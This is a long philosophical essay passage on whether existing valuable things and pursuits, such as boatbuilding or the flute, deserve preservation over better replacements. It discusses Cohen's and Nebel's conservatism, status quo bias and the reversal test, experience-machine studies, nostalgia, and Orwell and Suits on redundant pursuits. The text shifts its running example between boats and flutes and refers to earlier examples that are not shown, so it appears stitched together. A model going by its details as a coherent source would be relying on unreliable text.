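The argument behind this is that a thing valuable in itself is worth cherishing, and that anyone who cherishes a thing would have reason to regret its destruction as such. Someone who cares only about the amount of value in the world has no such reason once a replacement has made up the loss. Cohen noted that a person can say she will value a thing until something better comes along, but she can't decide to cherish it on those terms.

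Hardly anyone would wish for slightly better relationships with completely different people. A utilitarian can accept this but deny that it proves much, since it may only show that love distorts people's preferences in a way that is fortunate but not strictly rational. On this view, it is good for people to have attachments, but a thing doesn't deserve special treatment merely because it exists. This reply is strongest when someone is attached to the thing in question. It is less convincing for a great painting that nobody happens to love, since an impartial onlooker might still regret its destruction for the sake of a slightly better one. Critics also suspect that such regrets come from status quo bias, a charge that Nebel tried to answer in an earlier paper.

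Nebel agrees with Cohen that people should care about valuable things and not just about their value, but he doubts that this settles anything about replacement. Suppose someone owns one of Princess Diana's dresses and values it for its connection with her. She loses it while acquiring another of Diana's dresses, which is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. Even if she never thought of the first dress as a mere means to anything, it isn't obvious that she has more to regret than someone who loses a ten-dollar bill while picking up another.

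Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher who defends a different form of conservatism, makes a similar point with a painter called Jill. She wants to paint new pictures, but she isn't interested in maximizing the world's art, or particularly interested in preserving it. Quigley adds that Jill might destroy one of her own works to make another that she knows will be less valuable. She doesn't treat paintings as vessels of value, but she isn't a conservative either.

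Another reply accepts many of Cohen's verdicts but not his principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that a consequentialist, who judges actions by the value of their results, can count historical significance as valuable for its own sake. If people have built boats at the harbour for four hundred years, boatbuilding there has a kind of value that the new craft lacks, and the new craft may not be better overall. Sass allows that the reasons to preserve historically significant things may still seem stronger than the amount of value in them would suggest. A conservative could explain the difference as respect for a heritage, or as part of the virtue of staying connected with one. A consequentialist who only adds historical value to the comparison will still give up boatbuilding for any craft whose other merits outweigh that value.

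### How much better must the replacement be?

Cohen's bias has limits, but he declined to say where they lie. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Harry (2007) quotes him saying that philosophers like him care more about the ingredients of a cake than about the proportions. Harry objected that how much one value matters relative to another is also a philosophical question. The size of the bias matters to the boatbuilders, because a very small one would never save their craft, while a very large one would save it almost regardless of how much everyone else lost.

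In a review of the book that reprinted Cohen's essay, Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, writes the condition for replacing one thing with another as

y − x > Δ(x),

where x and y are the values of the old thing and the new one, and Δ(x) is the extra value that the old thing has because it exists. Suppose boatbuilding is worth 10 and gets an extra 2. The harbour should then switch to a craft worth 12.5 but not to one worth 11.

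Suppose it switches to the craft worth 11 anyway. That craft now exists, so it also gets the extra 2 and counts for 13. The builders were right to dread the change, but afterwards they should be glad of it, because the boats counted for only 12. They also can't correct their mistake by switching to the craft worth 12.5, which was good enough to replace the boats but falls short of 13.

It also matters whether improvements arrive gradually or all at once. If they arrive one at a time, each worth 1 more than the last, the people at the harbour will refuse the first and so never reach the tenth. But they should accept a single change from 10 to 20 if they can make it.

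Bader concludes that Cohen should not have tried to protect existing things by assigning them extra value. He finds it more promising to say that they have a status that people must respect. That is closer to how most people think about killing someone and replacing them with a happier person. They object because the person must be respected, not because being alive gave that person extra value.

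### Injustice and other bad things

Cohen did not want to keep everything that exists. McPherson reports that Cohen limited his conservative opinions to matters other than justice. Cohen also distinguished himself from political conservatives, who he thought were committed to conserving injustice. If the harbour's boats depended on forced labour, the age of that arrangement would not justify it. People can often keep a craft and end the abuse, but they could not do this with bear-baiting, because the sport consists of cruelty to the bear.

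McPherson thinks Cohen could not draw this line where he wanted it. Cohen believed justice requires society to correct inequalities that come from bad luck. But people's talents and circumstances are also given, so his conservatism implied that people should accept the same inequalities he wanted society to correct.

Bader raises a different difficulty. If existing counts in favour of good things, perhaps it should also count against bad ones. Suppose a bad practice worth −10 counts as −12 because it exists. Replacing it with a practice worth −11 will then look like an improvement. But the new practice will count as −13 once it exists, so replacing it with one worth −12 will look like an improvement too. A society could make itself miserable through a series of such replacements. Cohen therefore needs to explain why his bias applies only to good things.

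Quigley thinks people can become attached to bad arrangements as well as good ones, and that losing them hurts even when justice requires it. His example is suburban housing. People who settled in a suburb when nothing seemed wrong with it may since have learned that it is bad for the climate and for fairness. They are not to blame, and he thinks the harm of losing their way of life matters morally even if that way of life has to end.

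### Sandcastles, pleasures and a ruined college

Nebel sorts the views in this debate into three kinds. One is existential conservatism, which he attributes to Cohen. It holds that people have reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. McPherson uses the same name for something much broader, a general attitude of gratitude towards the world.

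Nebel thinks the principle covers too much. People may be sorry when a sandcastle disappears, but they have no reason to make it last forever. A permanent sandcastle might lose some of its value, but someone who lets it go for that reason seems to care about its value and not about the castle itself, which is the attitude Cohen objected to.

Pleasant sensations raise a similar problem. They are good in themselves, but a person has no reason to keep one when she could have one that feels slightly better. Nebel limits this claim to simple sensory pleasures. A parent, for example, would not welcome her delight in her child's success being abruptly replaced by greater delight in a meal.

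The principle also seems to protect the wrong things. Suppose that All Souls, the Oxford college Cohen loved, admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. If the changes could be reversed straight away, Cohen would surely have wanted that. But existential conservatism favours what exists now, so it gives some reason to keep the record label and none to bring back the old college. Quigley says the example isn't quite fair, since the new All Souls sounds worse than the old one, which would be reason enough to reverse the changes. He thinks the problem remains when the replacement is equally good. Cohen accepted that his view favoured a newly created thing over a lost one, and considered this a shortcoming.

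A philosopher could avoid the sandcastle problem by giving up the general rule. *Warrants to Conserve* (2021) proposes that certain ordinary properties of a thing, or the value that rests on them, directly justify conserving it. On this view, a philosopher could say that statues have such properties and sandcastles lack them. A defender of boatbuilding would need to name the property that her craft has, because the fact that people already practise it wouldn't be enough.

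O'Brien, in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), argues that intuitions about Cohen's cases don't favour his principle over ordinary theories of value, and offers a better test. The test compares two histories. In the first, a valuable thing exists throughout the past and ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the second, the same thing begins to exist at that moment and lasts for ever. The thing exists equally long in both, but is destroyed only in the first. O'Brien thinks that people who share Cohen's attitude will prefer the second history, and that a wide range of rival theories can't explain why.

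Applied to boats, the test is to compare a history in which people have always had wooden boatbuilding and then lose it with one in which they have always lacked it and then gain it, and to judge whether the first is worse. Quigley grants that this test isolates a conservative intuition but finds it very abstract. Cohen thought every sane person was conservative to some degree, but it would be odd to question someone's sanity because she saw no difference between the two histories.

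### Valuing and tradition

In a 2007 essay on immigration and culture, which McPherson quotes, Scheffler asked what it would mean to value things in general and yet "see no reason of any kind to sustain them". On his view, a person who values something sees herself as having reasons to protect it, and she does have those reasons if the thing is worth valuing.

Nebel calls this attitudinal conservatism. It favours existing things because valuing involves attachment, attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with something that doesn't exist yet. The builders may come to love the new craft more than they loved boats, but they can't love it now. The view also deals fairly well with the earlier examples. People want pleasant sensations without being attached to any particular one, and they can value a sandcastle partly because it won't last. The fellows of All Souls would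 remain attached to the college they remember, at least for a while.

Scheffler's account may also explain why pursuits so often have teachers and apprentices. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he described traditions as practices meant to ensure that what people value outlasts a single lifetime. A boatbuilder who trains an apprentice is trying to pass on a love of boats along with the skill. Scheffler also thought cultures survive by changing, so a builder who buys an electric saw has not necessarily broken with the tradition.

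Nebel thinks people can have reason to preserve things they don't value themselves. He doesn't value opera, but he thinks it would be wrong of him to let it disappear if he could easily prevent this. He thinks he should prevent the loss even if something new would replace opera and the people who love opera would come to value the replacement more, leaving them barely better off overall. His reason therefore can't just be that the loss would hurt them. He also thinks people have reason to preserve unappreciated works of art and planets too distant for anyone to be acquainted with. Attitudinal conservatism doesn't explain any of these cases.

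Quigley doubts that a theory of conservatism has to explain concern for remote ecosystems, which he says is hardly an everyday intuition. Nearly everyone, though, is loyal to some of the things in their own life, and he thinks this loyalty comes from familiarity. People give time and attention to a house, a car or a painting until it has a place in their lives, and losing it hurts. That pain is a reason to prefer something a person is attached to over something nobody is attached to.

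This makes restoration easy to understand, because the reason to undo a loss fades gradually as attachment does. It also makes the view less conservative than it appears. Someone who has spent years designing her dream home can be attached to a house that has never existed, and Quigley thinks it would be better to build her that house than a slightly more valuable one she didn't design.

Quigley still has to explain why people shouldn't train themselves out of such attachments, and his answer draws on Cohen's idea of accepting the given. Someone who is always looking for an improvement is likely to be miserable, even if she usually finds one. Much of the benefit of accepting the given comes from not comparing at all, so a contented person may need to leave many things alone until they cause real trouble. Quigley concludes that conservatism doesn't conflict with maximizing value, because a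 maximizer should count both the pain of loss and the benefit of being able to form attachments.

On Quigley's account, the builders would have a serious complaint if the harbour closed its boatyard tomorrow. Much of that complaint would disappear if the harbour let them work until they retired and then trained nobody else. People who had grown up watching the boats might still grieve, but in a century there might be nobody left with an attachment to lose. His account would still be a reason not to replace pursuits so often that nobody had time to grow attached to any of them, but it would not favour keeping boatbuilding in particular.

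### Can something be good for a craft?

Under Nebel's own proposal, object-affecting conservatism, we have reason to preserve a thing with "status-value" when, and because, its preservation is good for it. This reason doesn't depend on anyone's attachment to the thing. A thing has status-value if it is worth caring about for its own sake. People are the clearest examples. Nebel is inclined to include works of art and relationships, and he thinks that ending a friendship is bad for the friendship as well as for the friends.

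On this view, an existing thing has an advantage over its replacement because something that never exists can't be worse off for it. If the harbour gives up its boats, that may be bad for boatbuilding, but if it never takes up the new craft, there will be no such craft to be harmed. The view doesn't protect pleasure, which is good for people but has no good of its own. It doesn't protect the Nazi Party either, because although things could go well or badly for the party, it isn't worth caring about for its own sake.

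Nebel mentions a view, which he attributes to the philosopher Richard Kraut, that something can be good for a purposeful activity by helping it achieve its purpose. On this view, seasoned timber and keen apprentices would be good for boatbuilding, but it is less clear that lasting as long as possible would be. Nebel says that a conversation or a musical performance can have a proper end, and that prolonging it beyond that end may do it no good. A craft may also have passed its proper end if it survives only because a museum pays a few people to demonstrate it.

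The status-value requirement is harder to meet. Many people would say that a pursuit matters only for the sake of those who follow it or enjoy its results, much as Nebel thinks pleasure matters only for the sake of whoever feels it. If they are right, his principle gives no reason to keep boatbuilding. He leaves open how many kinds of thing have status-value, so a defender of boatbuilding would have to argue that it is one of them.

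### A pursuit is not a statue

All these accounts also face the problem that Cohen's main examples are particular things, such as a statue or a college, while a pursuit is a type of activity. The difference is easy to miss because "keep the boats" could mean at least three things: keeping the hulls now in the harbour, keeping the tradition passed from teacher to pupil in that harbour, or keeping wooden boatbuilding as something people do somewhere.

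One of these can be lost while another survives. The tradition may continue after the hulls rot, and if it ends, people on another coast may still build wooden boats. If everyone stopped, enthusiasts could revive the activity from old drawings, but that would not undo the break in the harbour's tradition.

Cohen's argument applies most easily to the tradition, which, like All Souls, has a history and can come to an end. It applies less easily to the type, because people can stop doing a type of activity but, strictly speaking, can't destroy it. There are also countless types that nobody has tried, so a conservative has to explain why the ones people already practise deserve more loyalty.

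The table applies Nebel's three principles to boatbuilding, understood as a valuable thing that can exist and cease to exist. That description fits boatbuilding as a tradition better than boatbuilding as a type.

| Situation | Existential | Attitudinal | Object-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builders love their craft | Reason to keep it | Reason for those who value it to keep it | Reason to keep it, if it has status-value and lasting is good for it |
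| People still build boats, but nobody values the craft | Reason to keep it | No reason | The same as above |
| The craft ended last year | No reason to revive it | Reason to revive it while people remain attached | Perhaps a reason to revive it |
| The craft ended centuries ago and nobody remembers it | No reason to revive it | No reason | Perhaps a reason to revive it |

Nebel does give one example that concerns a type. In discussing how an attitudinal conservative could treat pleasure, he imagines that people lose the capacity for sexual pleasure but become better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure. He thinks this would be regrettable in itself, not merely because of any loss of value. More generally, he thinks it is reasonable to hope that people will keep the particular ways of feeling good they have now, even if losing some would let them feel better overall.

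This is close to the missing-option claim, and many people will share the hope. But far fewer would feel the same regret about losing boatbuilding, because nearly everyone has some idea of what sexual pleasure is worth, and it is closely connected with love and family life. A reader may also doubt that intellectual pleasure could make up for the loss of sexual pleasure, but then she is rejecting the terms of the example.

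The love of variety could also explain the regret. On Nehring and Puppe's measure, losing a type of pleasure means losing the features only that type had. The two explanations differ when the new craft is exactly as distinctive as boatbuilding. Someone who cares only about variety should then be indifferent between the two crafts. Someone who still prefers boatbuilding, and isn't simply attached to it, has a conservative attitude towards a type of activity.

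Whether there is reason to keep the craft also depends on when someone asks. Today's builders value it, so on Scheffler's view they have reason to train apprentices and hope that the work will outlive them. If the craft dies out, people born a century later will have no attachment to it, so on the same view they will have no reason of this kind to revive it.

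## Is the wish to keep familiar pursuits only a bias?

The wish to keep a familiar pursuit may come from status quo bias, but the pursuit could still have value, because people can overrate good things. A father who wrongly thinks his daughter is the best violinist in the county may still be right that she plays well. A critic may suspect bias because people who grew up with wooden boats tend to want to keep them, while people who grew up without them rarely ask for any. She could mean that people overrate what they are used to, or that they are bad at predicting what they will enjoy in ten years. Psychologists have studied both tendencies.

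Much of the case for keeping a pursuit when something better could replace it rests on how people feel about losing things. If those feelings come from a bias, they are weaker evidence of what is valuable.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, count a preference for the status quo as a bias only when it is inappropriate. They cite a survey in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

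Status quo bias has replicated reasonably well. Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated four decision problems from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's 1988 paper, which made the bias famous, and found strong support for it in three.

Bostrom and Ord wanted to know whether the same bias lay behind opposition to raising human intelligence. Their test has four steps:

1. Someone judges that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad overall.
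2. Ask her whether a change in the opposite direction would be bad too.
3. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, which means that it is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. Ask her why. If she has no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning behind it is that a quantity can usually take many values and few of them are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one.

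To apply the test to the flute, we need a quantity. Suppose the people of a town spend an average of ten hours a week making music by hand, and a new machine would reduce this to five. A flute player who objects to the machine passes the test if she thinks fifteen hours would be better than ten, because she wants more handmade music than there is now. Bostrom and Ord say something similar about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes giving parents more control over their children's traits but seems to think they already have too much.

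If she says that fifteen hours would also be worse, she has to explain why ten is right. She may have a good answer. People choose their own hours, and more time with the flute means less time for sleep or for their children, so they may well have settled near the number that suits them. That answer is weaker once the machine arrives, because the best number of hours may then change.

### Reversing it twice

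The double reversal test addresses the objection that any change would be too disruptive or risky. In Bostrom and Ord's story, a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. People make up for it with a new gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the amount they lost. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were at the beginning. Nobody would think of poisoning the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for using the therapy would be strong even if the chemical had never got into the water.

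In the musical version, a long electrical fault shuts down the town's recorded music, and people are about to spend fifteen hours a week playing music instead of ten. To keep life as it was, the town installs the new machine, which brings the figure back to ten. When the fault clears, playing falls to five hours. Should the town bring back the fault to restore the ten hours?

Hardly anyone would say so. But in the original story, every way of preserving the old level harms people's brains. The town can get its ten hours back harmlessly by paying for lessons and holding more dances. It isn't absurd to favour this, so the double reversal test doesn't put someone who does in the same awkward position.

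### Where the tests strain

Bostrom and Ord designed both tests for a continuous quantity, but whether a society has any flutes at all is a yes-or-no matter. With only two possibilities, it would be no great coincidence if the present one were better. They also say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. Ending a pursuit altogether is a large change. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof.

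Bostrom and Ord did recognize several other reasons to keep things as they are. The United States might reasonably keep its customary measurements because switching to metric would cost too much, even if metric is better. They warn that people easily exaggerate such one-time costs, while the benefits are permanent. They add that "games and recreational activities are easy to invent". The rules of a game are easy to invent, but the teachers, tunes and friendships around a musical instrument take much longer to build up.

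Attachment can also justify keeping a familiar pursuit. In one experiment Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which need not be irrational. They think an ethical judgement about a change should count such feelings among its consequences, but allow for people misjudging how strong the feelings will be. This gives a reason to preserve flute playing for people who already play, but not for people born after it has disappeared, who would have no attachment to it.

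Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that inclinations like the wish to keep familiar pursuits probably have some lasting adaptive value. But even if a habit of caution has served people well in general, that would be little evidence that playing the flute in particular is worth keeping.

A more direct test for the flute is to swap the starting points. Suppose a society has always had the superior instruments and has never seen a wooden flute. If a traveller brought some flutes, a few people would probably take them up, as people do with unfamiliar instruments now, but I doubt many would feel that their lives had been lacking something. Most would surely refuse to give up one of their own pursuits for the flute, just as our flute players would refuse to give up the flute for a superior instrument.

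Each society prefers what it has, as the electricity customers did. If one ranking of pursuits is right for everyone, whatever their history, at least one society is mistaken. We can't learn which from the swap, because the people without flutes also have a status quo to protect and have never learned to play the flute. People who had lived with both instruments would be better judges, though they might favour whichever they learned first.

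### Can the bias be rational?

In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings, and American customers were furious. Nebel (2015) says in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that they objected to losing the old drink, not to the taste of the new one. He calls this status quo bias, but he doesn't define the bias as irrational, and he argues that it is sometimes fully rational.

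Nebel doesn't think being the status quo is enough to give people a reason to keep something. He imagines a genie offering to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road with no downsides. The genie would reverse the signs and give drivers vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would then see no reason to stay on the left. But if value conservatism is true, people have some reason to prevent changes that would destroy something valuable. Nebel applies this to practices and traditions as well as objects.

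An opponent of both higher and lower intelligence could then answer Bostrom and Ord that either change would damage existing ways of life. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the benefits of the change may still outweigh the loss. He doubts that it justifies a preference for the old Coke, which isn't valuable for its own sake, although some people might see it as part of their culture. A flute player has a better claim to be defending something valuable for its own sake.

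As a defence of the flute, this argument begs the question. Nebel says that he offers no new argument for value conservatism, and its critics suspect that the bias is what makes it attractive. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* calls the view a direct theoretical embodiment of the bias. Someone with that suspicion has no reason to accept the principle that Nebel uses to excuse the bias.

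But the critics can't use the reversal test to refute value conservatism either. Anyone who calls a preference irrational because it depends on a thing already existing has assumed that the view is false. Judgements from people with no present arrangement to protect would be better evidence. O'Brien's comparison of a history that loses a valuable thing with one that gains it comes closer to this, though loss aversion might still affect the answer. Nebel himself warns that even if the conservative principle is true, bias may lead people to give it too much weight.

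### The experience machine, turned around

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone would float in a tank and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Many philosophers have taken people's refusal to plug in as strong evidence against hedonism. Refusing to plug in also resembles the flute player's refusal of something more pleasant. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's question to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality.

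The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He told 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results:

| What students learned about their real life | Chose to return to it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

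When De Brigard added to the first version that life outside would be nothing like the life participants had known, 59% of them chose to stay in the machine.

If people cared about reality above everything, most should have chosen to leave the machine in every version. De Brigard concluded that people valued the life they were used to, whether or not it was real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* supports this reading by comparing the 13% who chose reality in the prison version with the large majority who choose it in Nozick's version. That comparison is unfair because people would want to avoid prison even without a status quo bias. The other two versions are more informative, and in those about half the students still chose to leave the only life they remembered. The groups were also very small, with only 24 students answering the prison version.

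Those who stayed may have had another reason. Basil Smith pointed out that leaving De Brigard's machine seems to mean losing everyone you know. Weijers (2018), in *Experience machine experiments*, therefore tested stories that offered different kinds of relationships. From further experiments, Weijers (2019) concluded that for many people, going home means going to the people they love. So some of what looks like a preference for the status quo may be attachment to particular people. Someone who won't trade her Thursday flute group for a better instrument could likewise be attached to the people in the group.

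In his 2013 paper, Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Asked what would be best for Boris, about 55% of 77 students chose the machine, compared with 16% who would plug into Nozick's. But the two stories differ in many ways. In an earlier study, Weijers compared two stories about Boris that differed mainly in whether he had already divided his life between the machine and reality. With the divided past, 60% of 124 students chose the machine, compared with 48% of 93 students without it. The divided past therefore raised the share choosing the machine by about 12 percentage points, far less than the gap between 16% and 55%.

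In Weijers's story, the machine was also much more enjoyable than reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people recruited online then said Boris should choose reality. Respondents could not answer that the lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia calls a serious mistake. Rowland replies that respondents also explained their choices, and only one of those 73 said it made no difference. That is a fair reply, but Boris gave up no happiness by choosing reality, so even a person who thought reality had only a slight chance of mattering would choose it. Similarly, people might happily keep the flute if they lost no pleasure by doing so, but give it up for slightly more pleasure.

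De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still suggests that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the refusals, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Because people come to love new ways of living, we have good reason to expect the flute's replacement to find devoted followers, but this doesn't mean that the flute had nothing to offer.

### Good because it exists

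In *The Existence Bias* (2009), the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall studied a simpler form of the bias and found that people rated an arrangement more favourably when they believed it was already in place. People also found a shape more attractive when the researchers described it as more common, and another experiment found a similar effect for taste. In *Longer Is Better* (2010), the same researchers gave people different ages for acupuncture, from 250 to 2,000 years. People thought better of acupuncture the older they believed it to be.

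Preferring what is old or common may sometimes be sensible. If people have used a treatment for 2,000 years, they would probably have noticed if it killed patients. It is harder to see why a shape should be prettier because it is more common. Someone who defends the flute by appealing to its age should therefore ask whether that age is evidence of a particular merit or only makes the flute seem better.

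But a bias towards whatever exists would favour fax machines as much as flutes, and hardly anyone worries that a good future would lack fax machines. The bias may make people overrate both, but it can't explain why they care so much more about flutes.

### Predicting one's own tastes

A flute player who says she will always want to play is making a prediction. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested predictions like hers in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), using more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one study, they asked some people whether they had had the same best friend and the same favourite music, food, hobby and holiday ten years earlier. They asked others whether these would be the same in ten years' time. People expected less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from the past decade.

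In another study of 170 adults, some said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite musician perform in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite musician from ten years ago perform in the coming week. The first group offered about 61% more, apparently because they expected to keep liking the same music.

The method compares one group's predictions with another group's memories, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, the researchers checked the answers against a survey that had followed the same Americans over time, but for tastes they relied on memory. Haas and Omura (2022) found a larger gap between remembered and predicted change among Americans than among Japanese people, and the Americans also took a more negative view of their past. So part of the gap may come from how people see their former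 selves. Also, a woman who expects her favourite hobby to change may not know what will replace it, so her present favourite is still her best single guess.

If the illusion is real, the flute player should be less confident that she will miss the flute in ten years. But someone who doesn't play should also be less confident that she will never play. In the earlier example based on Kreps's model, the option to play was worth 0.5 to a woman with a 0.1 probability of coming to prefer the flute. If she wrongly believed the probability was 0.02, she would value the option at only 0.1. People who underestimate how much their tastes will change can therefore do too much to protect today's favourites and too little to keep everything else available.

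### Nostalgia and flattering memories

Nostalgia differs from misjudging the future. The Swiss physician Johannes Hofer coined the word in 1688 for homesickness, which he considered a disease, but psychologists now use it for a sentimental longing for one's past. In *Nostalgia: Content, Triggers, Functions* (2006), Tim Wildschut, Constantine Sedikides and their colleagues found that people usually appear in their own nostalgic memories alongside those close to them, and that low mood and loneliness make people more nostalgic. In a typical experiment, people who recall a nostalgic event tend to report a better mood, higher self-regard and a stronger sense of being loved than people who recall an ordinary one.

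Such experiments may make nostalgia look too cheerful, because people asked for a nostalgic memory can pick a good one. Newman and colleagues (2020) asked people about the nostalgia they felt in daily life, and found that it was more mixed and tended to accompany lower wellbeing.

A man who longs for the flute may mostly miss the friends he played with, and reviving the instrument wouldn't bring them back. He can also take comfort in remembering the flute whether or not it survives. That comfort is therefore a weak argument for keeping a pursuit, though the friendships he remembers may be a good one.

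He may also remember things as more pleasant than they were. Terence Mitchell and colleagues (1997) followed people through a tour of Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday and a three-week bicycle trip in California. Many expected to enjoy the event more than they did at the time, and later remembered it more fondly than they had described it while it was happening. Other psychologists have found that the unpleasant feelings attached to a memory generally fade faster than the pleasant ones. Riders who choose a bicycle over faster ways to cross California may therefore overstate how pleasant such pursuits are, if they have forgotten the rain and the sore legs. They may still be right that the trip was worth it, since people don't judge an achievement only by how it felt at the time.

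So we should be more careful with fond accounts of pursuits that ended long ago than with what people say about one they took part in last week. If a pursuit still exists, a person can check her memory of it by doing it again. If she goes back to the flute group, sits in a cold hall beside an out-of-tune second flute, and still wants to return the following week, rosy memory probably isn't the reason.

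## Does a pursuit keep its point once nothing depends on it?

The flute player goes back to her cold hall every Thursday, although she gives nobody music they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Many pursuits have more practical use. A home cook feeds her family, and a sailor may need to cross the bay. Redundancy would remove that use from nearly all of them, and some writers have thought that carrying on would then be a kind of pretence.

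### Orwell's home-made table

George Orwell took up this question in chapter 12 of *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937). He was a socialist trying to explain why so many people recoiled from the mechanised future that other socialists promised. Machines were supposed to do the drudgery and leave people free for better things, and Orwell asked what those things would be. Digging, cooking, carpentry and playing the piano are all work to some people and play to others. If a machine frees a man from digging a trench, he may turn to carpentry, but another machine has freed him from that too.

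A person could still ignore the machine. Orwell imagines working eight hours a day in an insurance office and making himself a table in his spare time. He thinks this is somewhat artificial from the start, because a factory could make a better table. Machines have also done most of the skilled work before he begins. The boards come already planed and the legs already turned, and he can buy a plane that cuts any moulding, where a cabinet-maker of a century earlier needed a chisel, a gouge and a trained eye. Orwell expects future tools to make mistakes impossible and so leave no room for skill. He adds that crafts passed from master to apprentice would have died out long before then, as he thought tombstone carving had after about 1820.

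Orwell's main objection is to people who avoid easy tools by going back to harder ones, as a determined woodworker might go back to the chisel. He finds it absurd to imagine a citizen of utopia coming home from two hours in a tomato-canning factory and taking up handloom weaving, and he compares using archaic tools on purpose to eating dinner with stone implements. While a machine exists, he says, "one is under an obligation to use it", and he points out that nobody draws water from a well when there is a tap. He lived forty miles from London and could have walked there in two days with his luggage on a mule, but he says the walk would have been unbearable with a bus passing every ten minutes.

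Orwell saw the same contradiction in the way utopian novels treat character. Their heroes are brave and strong, although nothing in their world calls for courage or strength, so presumably they invent dangers and lift dumb-bells. Orwell compares them to a stockbroker who goes to the office in chain mail. *George Orwell's Dystopian Socialism* (Farrell, 2023) recounts that he went further in a later essay, having come to think that people may be unable even to imagine happiness except by contrast. The Cratchits in Dickens, for example, enjoy their Christmas goose because they rarely eat well. That would be a problem for a society of permanent plenty, but less so for a pursuit like hill walking, which makes people cold and hungry before they have supper.

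### Does anybody choose the slow way?

In his novel *News from Nowhere* (1890), William Morris had already imagined people living in a way Orwell thought impossible. Their England has excellent machines, including barges that move without oars, sails or any visible engine. People use machines for work that would be irksome by hand and do without them when they enjoy the handwork. They cut hay together in the summer and carve their own houses. The narrator passes a gang of men mending a road who look to him like a boating party at Oxford. An old man tells him that some people have begun to worry about running out of work.

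Morris's haymakers have an advantage over Orwell's weaver because somebody needs the hay. They have chosen a slow way to do a useful job, and they can see the full barn afterwards. But a machine could have filled the barn, so nobody needs them to make the hay by hand, and Orwell would ask why they don't feel silly doing it.

His answer depends on the claim that nobody ever wishes to do a thing in "a more cumbrous way" than he has to. Taken literally, this is false. Buses, trains and planes all go to Santiago de Compostela, in Spain, but in 2024 the pilgrims' office there gave certificates to nearly 500,000 people who had walked at least the last 100 kilometres to the city or cycled at least the last 200. It gave out fewer than 3,000 in 1986. Orwell himself was an exception. He wrote in 1940 that, outside his work, he cared most about gardening, especially growing vegetables. He could have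 bought vegetables, though growing them presumably saved him money.

Christopher Hsee and colleagues tested something close to Orwell's claim in *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness* (2010). Students with fifteen minutes to fill could hand in a questionnaire nearby and wait, or walk to a more distant place to hand it in and then walk back. They got a sweet at either place. When both places offered the same sweet, 32% of the students walked. When the places offered different sweets, which students liked equally well on average, 59% walked. The walkers reported feeling better afterwards than the students who waited, and so did students whom the researchers had told to walk.

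Some of the 59% may just have preferred the sweet that was further away. But the experiment suggests that Orwell was wrong about what people enjoy and partly right about what they will choose. About a third took the long way for no reward, while others seemed to want a reason, even a weak one. If so, redundancy could do harm by removing people's excuses to do things they would have enjoyed.

Orwell's examples also make his claim look stronger than it is, because most of them are things people do only for the result. Someone who just wants water, or wants to be in London, has no reason to prefer the slower method. But a pilgrim to Santiago wants to have walked there, which she can't do by taking a bus.

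### Games as the business of utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that choosing a worse method was the essence of playing a game. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts:

- The player aims at a state of affairs that she could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
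- She uses only the means that the rules permit.
- The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, so she may not carry the ball to the hole.
- She accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible.

By this definition, Orwell's objection to hand tools would also apply to golf. Golfers put what he calls "silly little difficulties" in their own way, but few people think them affected.

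Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply every material want and people have no psychological troubles left. Anything anyone did there, he argued, would be a game. One character, John Striver, gets bored and takes up carpentry, although he could have a house just by asking. Another, William Seeker, wants to do science and refuses to look up answers that the computers already hold. Both choose a less efficient method because of the activity it allows. Suits's Grasshopper concludes that playing games is the ideal of existence, and that the games people invent now might become their most valuable inheritance.

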